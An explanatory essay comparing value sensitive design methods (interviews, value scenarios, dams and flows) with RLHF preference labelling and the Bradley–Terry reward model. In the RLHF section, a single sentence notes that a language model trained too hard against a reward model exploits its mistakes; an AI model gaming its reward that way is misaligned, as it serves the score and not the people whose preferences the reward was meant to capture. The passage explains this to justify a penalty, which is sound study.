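# Stakeholder Interviews and Crowdsourced Preference Ratings as Sources of Human Values for Language Models

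## Two ways of asking people what they want from an AI system

Value sensitive design and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of finding out what people want from a technology and building it accordingly. Value sensitive design grew out of the study of how people use computers. Since the mid-1990s, its practitioners have talked to the people a system will affect and used what they heard in the design. RLHF is a newer method from machine learning. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to compare answers from a language model and mark the better one, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Writers in both fields use the term "human values" for what they collect, though they collect very different things.

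### Why language models need human judgments

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pre-training, its developers adjust it on an enormous collection of documents until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The resulting model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

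Developers call this further training post-training. Some of it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because tasks such as arithmetic have right answers. But suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through before bed. Neither reply contains an error. Most people could say which they would rather receive, but hardly anyone could write a rule that picks the better reply every time. RLHF makes use of this difference. As Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

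### Values, preferences and norms

The working definition of a value in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) is "what is important to people in their lives", with the emphasis on ethics and morality. A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given setting. In a pharmacy, for example, privacy is a value that many customers hold, and the expectation that the pharmacist won't read out a prescription in front of the queue is a norm. A customer who picks a shop with a private counter over one without shows a preference, but an onlooker can't tell whether privacy had anything to do with it, because the shop may have been nearer.

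In reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert warns that both senses appear in the RLHF literature and that writers don't always say which they mean.

Preferences also differ by how an observer learns of them. A man may sincerely tell his doctor that sleep matters more to him than television, yet most nights let the next episode start and go to bed at one. His stated preference, the one he gives when asked in general terms, is for sleep, while his revealed preference, the one his choices imply, is for another episode. It would be rash to call either one his real preference, because the late nights may show what he wants or only that the next episode starts by itself. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that designers of recommendation software have long argued over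 which kind a system should follow.

People often have no settled ranking until somebody asks for one. They form a judgment on the spot, and the wording of the question or the layout of the screen helps shape it. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. This problem affects both methods, since an interviewer's prompt can steer an answer just as a badly designed rating page can.

### Value sensitive design

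The founders of value sensitive design wanted engineers to judge a system by its effect on human values as well as by its reliability and efficiency. They held that designers build values into technology whether or not they mean to, and should consider those values early, while the design can still change. Practitioners have since applied the approach to many technologies, including implantable medical devices and information systems for countries dealing with past atrocities.

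Its most useful distinction is between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. When a manager asks a chatbot to draft a reference for a former employee, the manager is a direct stakeholder. The employee, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved, is an indirect one. Friedman and colleagues require designers to justify leaving a group out as well as including one. Designers must also be open about their own values and about those the project explicitly supports. *About VSD*, the research group's own introduction, distinguishes both from the values of stakeholders, so that a team doesn't mistake its own convictions for a finding about stakeholders.

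The work combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and teams go back and forth between them. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) describes an early case about informed consent to cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor. For a problem like this, the team's conceptual work is to decide what informed consent would require of a browser and whose consent is in question. In the empirical part, the team finds out what people understand about cookies and what they mind, using interviews, surveys, observation or any other social science method. In the technical part, it examines how existing browsers handle cookies, or designs one that handles them better.

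Researchers choose people because they have a stake in the system, and ask them open questions about what matters to them, why, and what might go wrong. They draw out answers with semi-structured interviews, value scenarios (short stories about a technology in wide use over many years) and Envisioning Cards (a printed set of prompts for design teams), three of the 14 methods in the 2017 survey. The resulting data are mostly people's accounts of their circumstances and reasons, which the researchers then sort by theme. Disagreements remain visible in these accounts. Friedman and colleagues treat tensions between values as normal, whether within one person or between societies, and expect the balance to shift over time.

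They acknowledge that the approach has no formula for settling those tensions. They also say that each method takes skill, so an expert will carry it out differently from a novice. This is a weakness if another team should be able to reproduce the result, and a more serious one if somebody has to turn the result into training data.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and applied it to language models from 2019. Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI reused its methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes in how it collected the data. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues,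 2022) described Anthropic's own assistant. After developers prepare the model to respond in the form of a conversation, the procedure has three steps.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rank answers from its models, choosing people who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive and harmful material. A contractor read a request, usually one that a customer had typed, and ranked between four and nine answers to it. Each ranking was then split into pairs, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Anthropic's workers held their own conversations with the model. At every turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic gathered roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

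To train a reward model, developers alter a language model so that it reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the answer people preferred tends to get a higher number than the one they rejected. The training data consist of requests, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred.

**Optimising the language model.** The language model now writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. OpenAI used about 31,000 requests at this stage, which involves no human ratings. The reward model only approximates what people like, so training too hard on its scores leads the language model to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving far from its starting version.

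The effect was large enough that OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

The raters' task varied more than the procedure suggests. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The Anthropic interface let workers show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

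Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Any two of OpenAI's raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers and their workers agreed on about 63 per cent of a sample, where chance would give 50. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for most of its data nobody knows which choices other raters would have disputed.

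Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that they had fitted the model to the "stated preferences" of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and didn't claim to have captured human values in general. Even the term "stated preferences" is debatable. A rater makes a choice, which looks like a revealed preference, but makes it for pay, under instructions, and usually about a request that somebody else sent. OpenAI's contractors couldn't see what the customer wanted the answer for. In the terms of value sensitive design, such a rater is guessing on behalf of a stakeholder without being a direct or indirect stakeholder in that exchange.

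### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF was most of what people meant by post-training. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, describes it as one component among several and says much of the new effort goes into rewards that a computer can check. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* works on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can compare the model's answer with a known solution. Human taste still matters in these tasks because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, a test of correctness doesn't settle whether, or how much, to reward style, consistency or length as well.

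Developers increasingly use rubrics to evaluate answers to open-ended requests. A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer, and a language model marks the answer against each one. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, one criterion will be that the answer gives exactly five. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically.

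Language models also do much of the comparing. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written ruleset, which the company calls a constitution. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, gives a model the complete text of Claude's constitution, a request and several candidate answers, and instructs it to explain in two or three sentences which answer is best and then give that answer's number. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and of a judgment from a leading model at under a cent.

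Lambert thinks AI models have largely taken over from people in writing example answers. The evidence is mixed on whether they can also replace people in comparing answers. Academic studies find that AI-generated comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased in ways that can carry over into the trained model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most providers still rely heavily on RLHF but reveal little about the process. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a current chatbot's behavior comes from human ratings. Some of these ratings now come from ordinary users, since ChatGPT has at times shown them two answers and asked them to choose one.

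The move to rulesets has mostly changed which human judgments enter training rather than removed them, since people still write the rules. Anthropic's newer constitution explains the reasoning behind its principles, and OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Language model training therefore now includes the kind of reasons an interviewer would collect, but they are chiefly the companies' own.

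### Questions to put to any method

One test of a method is whether it records reasons, context and dissent. Two raters may choose the same answer, one because it is cautious and the other because it is short. A developer who knows only which answer they chose can't predict how either would rate one that is cautious but long. Context matters because a nurse and a frightened parent may need different answers to the same question about a dose. A method preserves dissent if a minority's objection still appears in the record after someone adds up the results.

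A developer can't train a reward model directly on a recorded interview, because reward models are trained on comparisons or scores and the recording contains neither. Someone has to convert it, and each decision they make risks losing what made the interview worth doing.

A method's reach should be measured by how many people take part, but the large numbers reported for RLHF count labels. Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of their data, and one interviewer could talk to that many people in a few weeks.

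## How interviews, value scenarios and Envisioning Cards draw out values

Interviewers in value sensitive design usually start from something concrete, such as a camera, a hypothetical event or a task the person has just finished, and work back from the person's reaction to the value behind it. They do this because people use many concepts that they can't describe on demand. In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues see some merit in asking people directly what a value such as privacy means to them, since people can then define it in their own terms, but they warn that direct questions soon prove inadequate.

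### A judgment, a reason and a changed case

The interviewer first asks for a judgment, typically whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to do a certain thing, and then asks why, sometimes more than once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video monitoring system. When the interviewer asks why, the person doesn't mind the family knowing that visitors come, since this keeps them from worrying, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When the interviewer asks why again, the person explains that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The interviewer learns from the first answer that the person wants to reassure the family while keeping something from them, but needs the second answer to learn what that is.

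The interviewer then changes the case to test the participant's reason. In a study of public records, Munson and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be with a search by state, then by city, by neighbourhood, by home address and by a person's full name. Somebody who accepts a search by city but refuses a search by name probably objects to being singled out rather than to open records in general. An interviewer can also describe two people who disagree, each with a reason, and ask which one is closer to the participant's own view. The interviewer asks all participants the same core questions but can follow up on anything unexpected.

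### Cameras over a public plaza

In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) applied these techniques to a real installation. They mounted a high-definition camera on a university building above a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live video on a 50-inch screen that covered an office window. One purpose was to see whether a screen could give an office worker some of the benefits of a real view. The office worker was the direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders.

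The team gave a short paper survey to 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 120 people for about 20 minutes each, 30 in the plaza and 90 in the office. Of those in the office, 30 faced the screen, 30 the real window and 30 a closed curtain. People at the window or the curtain had to imagine the screen.

The interview script appears in a companion report by Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2005), *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"*. Interviewers asked people in the plaza whether the display was all right, and brought up privacy only if the participant hadn't. They then asked participants to imagine the picture shown in an apartment nearby instead of an office in the building, then in an apartment in Tokyo, thousands of homes in the city, thousands in Tokyo and millions around the world. At the end they asked about recording the picture as well as showing it, and they asked for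 a reason at every step.

In the survey, 22 per cent of people (27 per cent of the women and 17 per cent of the men) said the display violated their privacy. Forty-five per cent accepted the screen in all seven places the survey listed, 16 per cent rejected it in all seven, and the remaining 39 per cent accepted it in some places but not others. Recording troubled people much more. Depending on sex and location, between 53 and 93 per cent of interviewees thought it was not all right.

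### From transcripts to categories

The interviews filled about 1,160 single-spaced pages. To compare them, the researchers wrote a coding manual, which lists categories of answers, defines each one, illustrates it with a few remarks from the interviews and gives rules for applying it.

Four researchers met frequently over six to eight months and read passages aloud. One participant had objected that people across the city didn't need to know what happened by the fountain, and wondered about being seen kissing somebody. The researchers first took this as a claim about who has a legitimate use for the information. Other participants talked about staying anonymous, so the researchers made privacy a broad category, placed legitimate use and anonymity under it, and looked for further kinds, such as control over information. They built the manual from half of the interviews and then applied it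 to all of them. It was 36 pages long and had ten main categories of reason, including welfare, informed consent, property and personal interest.

A coder first decides what the participant's judgment is, then marks each reason the participant gives. This coding loses some of what people say. A participant who remarked "that's okay, but it's getting a little bizarre" is coded as a yes, in a subcategory for cautious answers. If a participant says the camera would be fine for security, the coder marks the judgment as uncodable, because the interviewer never offered security as the purpose. If the participant says it would be fine *only* for security, the coder marks the judgment as a no.

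To check that the manual didn't depend on one person's reading, a second trained coder recoded 24 of the 120 interviews. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 per cent of passages and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Friedman and colleagues reported high kappas of 0.92 for judgments and 0.82 for reasons.

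These figures aren't comparable with agreement rates among RLHF raters. Two raters may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and that disagreement is information about their preferences. Coders are interpreting the same person's words, so if they disagree, at least one has misread the transcript or the words are ambiguous. High agreement between coders does not prove that the categories are the right ones, since both coders learned the same manual.

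### Different reasons for the same answer

The interviews about the plaza camera explained an odd pattern in the percentages. Among the people whose answers varied with the location of the screen, 80 per cent objected to a screen in a single apartment near the campus, but only 66 per cent objected to screens in thousands of homes in the same city. This is odd because a harm normally looks worse when it spreads. But some interviewees had been thinking about physical danger. One found a viewer in Tokyo less "creepy" than a man in a nearby apartment, who could walk over to the plaza. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a large audience could even seem safer, because more people could help if something went wrong. A show of hands would have produced only the percentages, and someone reading them might have put the pattern down to carelessness.

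The reasons also showed what the two sides disagreed about. People who accepted the screen often said it was just like a window or television, while people who rejected it more often said that it extended what others could see. The researchers coded about a third of each side's reasons as being about what the technology does. Informed consent came up in 38 per cent of the objections on average and in none of the approvals. A designer could address that objection. Of the survey participants who thought the display violated their privacy, only 36 per cent thought it still would if a large sign announced the camera.

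### Patients with implanted heart devices

A second study addressed a harder design problem with far fewer participants. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators can communicate by radio, and in 2008 researchers showed that an attacker with home-made equipment could change the settings of one model or make it deliver a large shock. A strong password would keep attackers out, but it could also lock out staff at an unfamiliar hospital when the patient arrives unconscious.

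Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, presented eight possible security systems to patients at a Boston clinic. They made a rough physical model of each because people find it hard to judge a security system from a description, and even harder to keep eight apart. They interviewed 17 patients and used 13 of the interviews, excluding two incomplete ones and two with irregularities in the questions. The 13 patients' average age was 68. Each patient heard how every system worked, discussed its good and bad points, and then named the ones they liked, disliked and would choose. The researchers could code these final answers for 11 patients.

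| Security system | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| The same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks access while worn | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband that also warns of magnets and calls an ambulance | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wristband with extra functions the patient picks | 0 | 4 | 1 |
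| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient | 3 | 0 | 3 |

*Number of patients out of 11, calculated from the percentages in Denning and colleagues.*

Six patients disliked the visible tattoo, but not all for the same reason. A Jewish patient said a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp. Another patient associated tattoos with drunks. A third had nothing against tattoos but didn't want to look like a person who has one. Ultraviolet ink would satisfy the third patient but might do nothing for the first. If all three had only ticked "dislike", the engineers couldn't have known about these differences.

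Patients' objections to the other systems were just as specific. One patient compared the bracelet to the Scarlet Letter, the badge of shame in Hawthorne's novel. Another asked why she or anyone should have to wear a sign that something was wrong with them. Several patients objected to the implant that detects emergencies because it changed its settings without alerting them. Denning and colleagues note that a sound or vibration could fix this.

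The general questions were less revealing. Ten of 12 patients said they weren't worried about someone changing their device's settings without permission, yet seven of nine agreed that something should be done to protect future devices. (The totals vary because some answers were too unclear to code.) If an engineer had asked only one of these questions, their conclusion about whether patients cared about security would have depended on which one they asked, and neither answer would have helped them choose between a wristband and a tattoo.

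### Value dams and flows

Interviews like these leave the design team with conflicting reactions, which it can act on using a two-step rule called value dams and flows. The team first removes any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects. These objections are the dams. The team then favours the remaining options that a good share of people find appealing, which are the flows. Friedman and colleagues put the working threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, and say that how to set it is an open research question.

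The order of the steps affects which system is chosen. In a vote for the best-liked heart device system, the wristband that calls an ambulance would win with five supporters, and the three patients who disliked it would have to accept it. Dams and flows rules out the wristband at the first step because of those three patients. Other teams have used the rule to choose features and workplace policies for a software company's shared code library, and to decide what information about teenagers a phone should never collect for their parents.

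However, applying the rule strictly to the 11 heart patients would have eliminated seven of the eight systems. No patient disliked the eighth, a device held by medical staff, but only three liked it. Denning and colleagues therefore looked instead for a set of systems that would give every patient at least one they didn't dislike, and as many patients as possible one they liked. The staff-held device met the first condition. Adding the ambulance wristband gave seven of the 11 patients a system they liked. The ultraviolet tattoo was unpopular, but adding it raised that number to nine, because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others in the set. The remaining two patients liked none of the eight systems.

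This solution respects minorities in a different way, by giving them something of their own that others can ignore. But emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had, hospitals would need equipment and training for all three, and regulators would have to approve each one. Some products, such as a camera in a plaza, can't be split into versions for different groups.

In a sample of 11, one person is 9 per cent, so a single objection could be enough to veto an option. In the 2017 survey's version, the veto rule depends on strong objections, but Denning and colleagues recorded whether patients disliked a system without measuring how strongly, so mild distaste would count the same as being reminded of a concentration camp.

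### Value scenarios

Everyone in these studies had something in front of them to react to. When a technology doesn't exist yet, or hasn't had time to change anything, researchers can write a story about it. Designers have long used short scenarios to work out how one person would use one feature. A value scenario is broader. Friedman and colleagues list six elements: direct and indirect stakeholders, key values, widespread use, indirect effects, use over a longer period, and effects on a whole social system. A scenario may stress some of these over others.

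Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 value scenarios to prepare for a 2010 study of phones that let parents monitor their teenage children. The 2017 survey reprints one called "One Dad's Dilemma". Paul, a widower in California, is close to his 14-year-old son Ben, who has started to spend more time with friends. At work, Paul hears from Betty that her husband has secretly installed an app on their daughter's phone that lets parents read messages and switch on the microphone. Paul is appalled, but Betty tells him that a parent who doesn't use such a tool is negligent, and after a while he gives in. For several months he finds the app oddly comforting, and everything Ben has told him turns out to be true. He also learns things about Ben's best friend Jon that Jon's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether to tell them. Then Ben catches him looking at the website, storms out and throws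 the phone away, and their relationship never quite recovers.

In this scenario, Jon and his parents become indirect stakeholders without ever using the app, whereas an ordinary scenario could have ended with a reassured father. Betty's remark shows the systemic effect, because once enough parents use the app, a parent who doesn't starts to look irresponsible. Paul's change of mind would be hard to predict from a survey of parents taken before the app spread, since he would have said he was against it.

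In *Envisioning Large-Scale Effects of Teaching Values in Design*, a 2021 conference paper, Kok, Eriksson and Nilsson compare the two kinds of scenario, using their own design teaching as the subject. In the ordinary scenario, two students take a course on values, get better reviews from users and start a company. In one of the value scenarios, a graduate of the same kind of course joins a firm that has no interest in values. She works unpaid overtime to do what she was taught and burns out, although the firm later adopts her approach. The same people wrote both versions and knew what the second was supposed to bring out, so the comparison illustrates the method but can't show that it reliably finds harms other scenarios miss.

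Stakeholders can also write the stories themselves. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, service providers, police officers and other community members to write about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. They were told that there were no right answers and that the story could be true or invented. One young man would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that a hitchhiker with a phone to her ear is less likely to be picked up by someone dangerous, even if the phone doesn't work. Another young man didn't think phones kept people safe, because anyone who called the police about a crime might be beaten up later for informing. A team that took "safety" to mean a quick way to call the police would have built something he had good reason not to use.

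### Envisioning Cards

The Envisioning Cards turn the elements of a value scenario into separate prompts. The set has 32 cards under four criteria (stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness). Pervasiveness covers what happens when many people in different places use the technology. Each card has a title and a picture on the front, and the back gives the criterion, explains the theme and sets a short design activity. One of the time cards is about reappropriation, when people use a technology in ways its makers didn't plan, and one of the pervasiveness cards is about political realities. Teams have used the cards to work on persuasive advertising profiles and, according to *About VSD*, national health care systems in East Africa.

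Kok and colleagues used prompts adapted from the cards in a session on their own teaching. Under stakeholders, they listed the people who would deal with the teaching directly, five roles that it would affect indirectly, the benefits and harms for each, and anyone who might use it for bad ends. Under time, they imagined the teaching in wide use five years on and considered its effects on work, friendship, health and people who couldn't afford it. Under values, they picked three that the teaching should support and five that it put at stake. For pervasiveness, they pictured one person in a given role, then ten, then 100, then 1,000, and asked what would emerge. They then wrote their scenarios from the answers.

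Yoo and colleagues held sessions with homeless young people, service providers and police officers. Participants first used materials such as paper and clay to build a model of a phone that might keep a homeless young person safe. They then picked one of 11 stories from the earlier study by Woelfer and colleagues and considered whether their phone would help in that situation. They wrote on a form what they would change, or why nothing needed changing. The researchers also used Envisioning Cards as prompts.

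### Asking stakeholders and imagining them

Both sessions used value sensitive design methods, but only Yoo and colleagues heard from the people the design was for. The three teachers produced a thoughtful list of what students and employers might care about, but the items were guesses. "One Dad's Dilemma" is also a guess, which researchers wrote to prepare for a study with parents and teenagers. Unlike an interview, a card exercise among designers is evidence of what the designers can imagine rather than of what stakeholders think. Friedman and colleagues treat this imagining as useful preparation for talking to people, who can then confirm or correct it.

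The plaza study supports insisting on the correction. None of the 15 men who sat in front of the working screen objected to putting it in a nearby apartment, but more than 40 per cent of the 30 men in the office who had to imagine the screen did. Women's answers did not differ significantly between the real and the imagined screen. The groups are small, but if men can't predict how they would judge a device once they were enjoying it, designers should be cautious about predicting how strangers would react.

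In practice, experts write many of the scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a 2025 review by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, examined 59 computing papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology, in value sensitive design and elsewhere. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to gather stakeholders' needs and values. The most common level of participation, in 21 papers, was the lowest of the four the reviewers defined, in which people rank, comment on or choose between existing options. Experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21. A participant who picks from a researcher's options is in much the same position as a rater comparing two answers. How much a scenario can reveal about people's values depends on whether participants can bring up something the researchers hadn't thought of.

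### Criticisms and replies

In 2009 Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, who shared the aims of value sensitive design, objected to the lists of values that its founders had published as a guide for designers. A researcher who arrives with a list that includes privacy, trust and autonomy is likely to find those values. The critics wanted researchers to start with the setting and let people express values in local terms.

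Friedman and colleagues concede much of this. They write that such lists are incomplete at best, and that at worst people misuse them to put some values above others that matter just as much. They still think a list is useful in organisations where nobody has thought about values before, and recommend using it alongside open methods such as interviews and stories by stakeholders. The plaza study supports both sides. The researchers drew their categories from the transcripts and revised them as they read. But they kept a category in the final manual for the private content of information, which no participant had used, because theorists regard it as a standard part of privacy. Participants also cited enjoyment and the resemblance to a window, which wouldn't appear on most lists of moral values.

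The questions, like the categories, can steer people. Friedman and colleagues accept that asking about privacy may have made interviewees more concerned than they would otherwise have been, and say their results may be an upper bound. But they didn't mention privacy when recruiting or in the opening questions, and between 50 and 83 per cent of interviewees, depending on the group, said that the display did not violate their privacy. They also accept that coding loses some of each person's story, but they used it to find patterns across 120 people. In other work with fewer participants, they used narrative analysis.

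The researcher also influences the result. Borning and Muller argued in 2012 that researchers should say who they are and where they stand. Alan Borning was criticising an approach he had helped to found, and the 2017 survey he co-wrote adopts the recommendation. As a model, the survey quotes a team working in Rwanda, whose members described their professions, home countries and experience in the region, and declared their independence from the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Such a statement helps readers look for bias but does not remove it. In the plaza study, Friedman and colleagues say that when a passage had more than one legitimate reading, their theory and research questions helped them choose between the readings. They published the whole manual so that another team could use it or change it. This seems a better safeguard than a personal statement, because a sceptic can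 see where a different choice would have led to a different count.

Noëmi Manders-Huits raised a more basic problem in 2011. Finding out that people hold a value doesn't establish that a design ought to serve it, and value sensitive design has no explicit ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. In the plaza example, the men who enjoyed the view saw little wrong with it, while about half of the women in the plaza objected to a screen in a nearby apartment. More interviews won't settle how to weigh the people who benefit against the people on display. Applying value dams and flows would favor the women's objection, but the method's threshold is a rule of thumb with no moral argument behind it.

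According to the 2017 survey, a team can settle which values its project supports through a principled analysis and a public process, and should turn to philosophy for working definitions. On one urban planning simulation, for example, the designers personally leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, so the team held regular reviews to check that it was doing so. This approach makes the moral choice visible and open to argument, but it doesn't tell a team which values to commit to.

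Sample size is the most obvious weakness. Denning and colleagues say their group, which came from a single clinic, was too small for definitive statistics. The plaza interviews reached 120 people, but 90 per cent of them were between 18 and 25, and splitting them by sex and location left 15 in each group. It is some reassurance that the judgments of the 30 people interviewed in the plaza did not differ significantly from those of the 750 who filled in the survey, although a group of 30 would reveal only fairly large differences. The survey is plainly better for estimating how many people object to something. The interviews were better for finding out what the objections were, and a reason given by only one patient in 13 can still be worth designing for.

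More interviews would help, but conducting them is only part of the work. The 120 plaza interviews took about 40 hours at 20 minutes each, while four people spent more than half a year working out how to interpret them. Researchers have since used AI to interview tens of thousands of people, so sorting the answers is now the larger problem.

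## What a pairwise label keeps and what it discards

The disagreement among OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters leaves open whether a developer who collected enough choices could work out why raters made them. We can answer this by working through the mathematics that turns the choices into a reward model, which is short enough to do by hand.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a rater will choose answer A over answer B:

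P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the user's request, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards that the reward model gives the two answers. The logistic function σ turns any difference t between rewards into a probability (e is about 2.718). If the rewards are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and to 88 per cent if it is 2 higher.

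Developers don't know the rewards in advance. They look for the ones that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss:

Loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over all recorded comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training shifts the rewards to reduce this loss.

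Both formulas use only the difference between two rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the predictions. The labels therefore don't fix a zero point. A rater who picks the milder of two insults leaves the same kind of record as one who picks the better of two excellent replies, and nothing in that record marks the insults as unacceptable.

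### Different populations, the same reward

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep a deposit. Answer A is one sentence long. Answer B gives the same conclusion, along with how certain it is and where to check it. A developer shows both answers to 100 raters.

In one population all 100 raters waver, and each would pick A 60 per cent of the time. In another, 60 raters always pick A because it is short, and 40 always pick B because a chatbot once misled them. If the developer asks everybody once, both populations produce about 60 choices for A and 40 for B. Writing d for A's lead over B, the loss is

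Loss = −60 ln σ(d) − 40 ln σ(−d)

This is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model gives A the same lead in both populations, and asking more raters would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

The next stage of training can make this modest lead decisive. According to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, ideal training at this stage multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(βd), where β is larger when the developer penalises the language model less for moving away from its starting version. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained model gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. That would suit the waverers well enough, but 40 of the divided raters would almost always get the answer they reject.

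*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous A-or-B labels can separate such populations. It also considers people who have no preference but must choose, and so in effect toss a coin. If 20 raters always pick A and 80 toss a coin, A again gets 60 choices.

| 100 raters | Choices for A | Raters who contradict themselves when asked twice | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
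|---|---|---|---|
| All waver, picking A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60 always pick A, 40 always pick B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 always pick A, 80 toss a coin | 60% | 40% | 80% |

*Expected results, calculated with the model of Saravanan and colleagues.*

Asking the same people twice shows how much of their disagreement is a lasting split. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts an earlier answer, is half the variance between people in their average answer (counting A as +1 and B as −1). Repeated questions can't identify raters who answer at random because they have no preference, since 80 people who waver between A and B would contradict themselves just as often. The developer has to offer a "no preference" option to tell the two groups apart.

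These cases call for different responses. A developer can average out the choices of raters who waver, but may want to give divided raters different answers, and should probably find out more before training on labels from raters who chose at random. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that using ordinary labels alone identified the right response little better than chance, while adding both repeated questions and a "no preference" option made the choice reliable. However, they used 512 ordinary labels per question, whereas OpenAI mostly paid for one.

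Carelessness is harder to detect. If all 100 raters prefer A but read only one comparison in five and click at random on the rest, A gets 60 per cent of the choices, and the raters contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time, as the waverers do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe careless raters this way and propose checking raters for self-consistency, since there is no correct label to check them against. A conscientious rater who finds two answers almost equally good could do badly on such a check.

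Asking the raters the same question again would show that the 60 and the 40 have stable preferences, but not why. A developer who also recorded which rater made each choice might notice that the 60 pick the shorter answer to other requests too. The labels would still not record that a chatbot had misled the other 40. If the developer had asked for reasons, somebody might have thought of a third answer, a single sentence with a link to the relevant law, that could suit all 100.

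### How a third answer changes the winner

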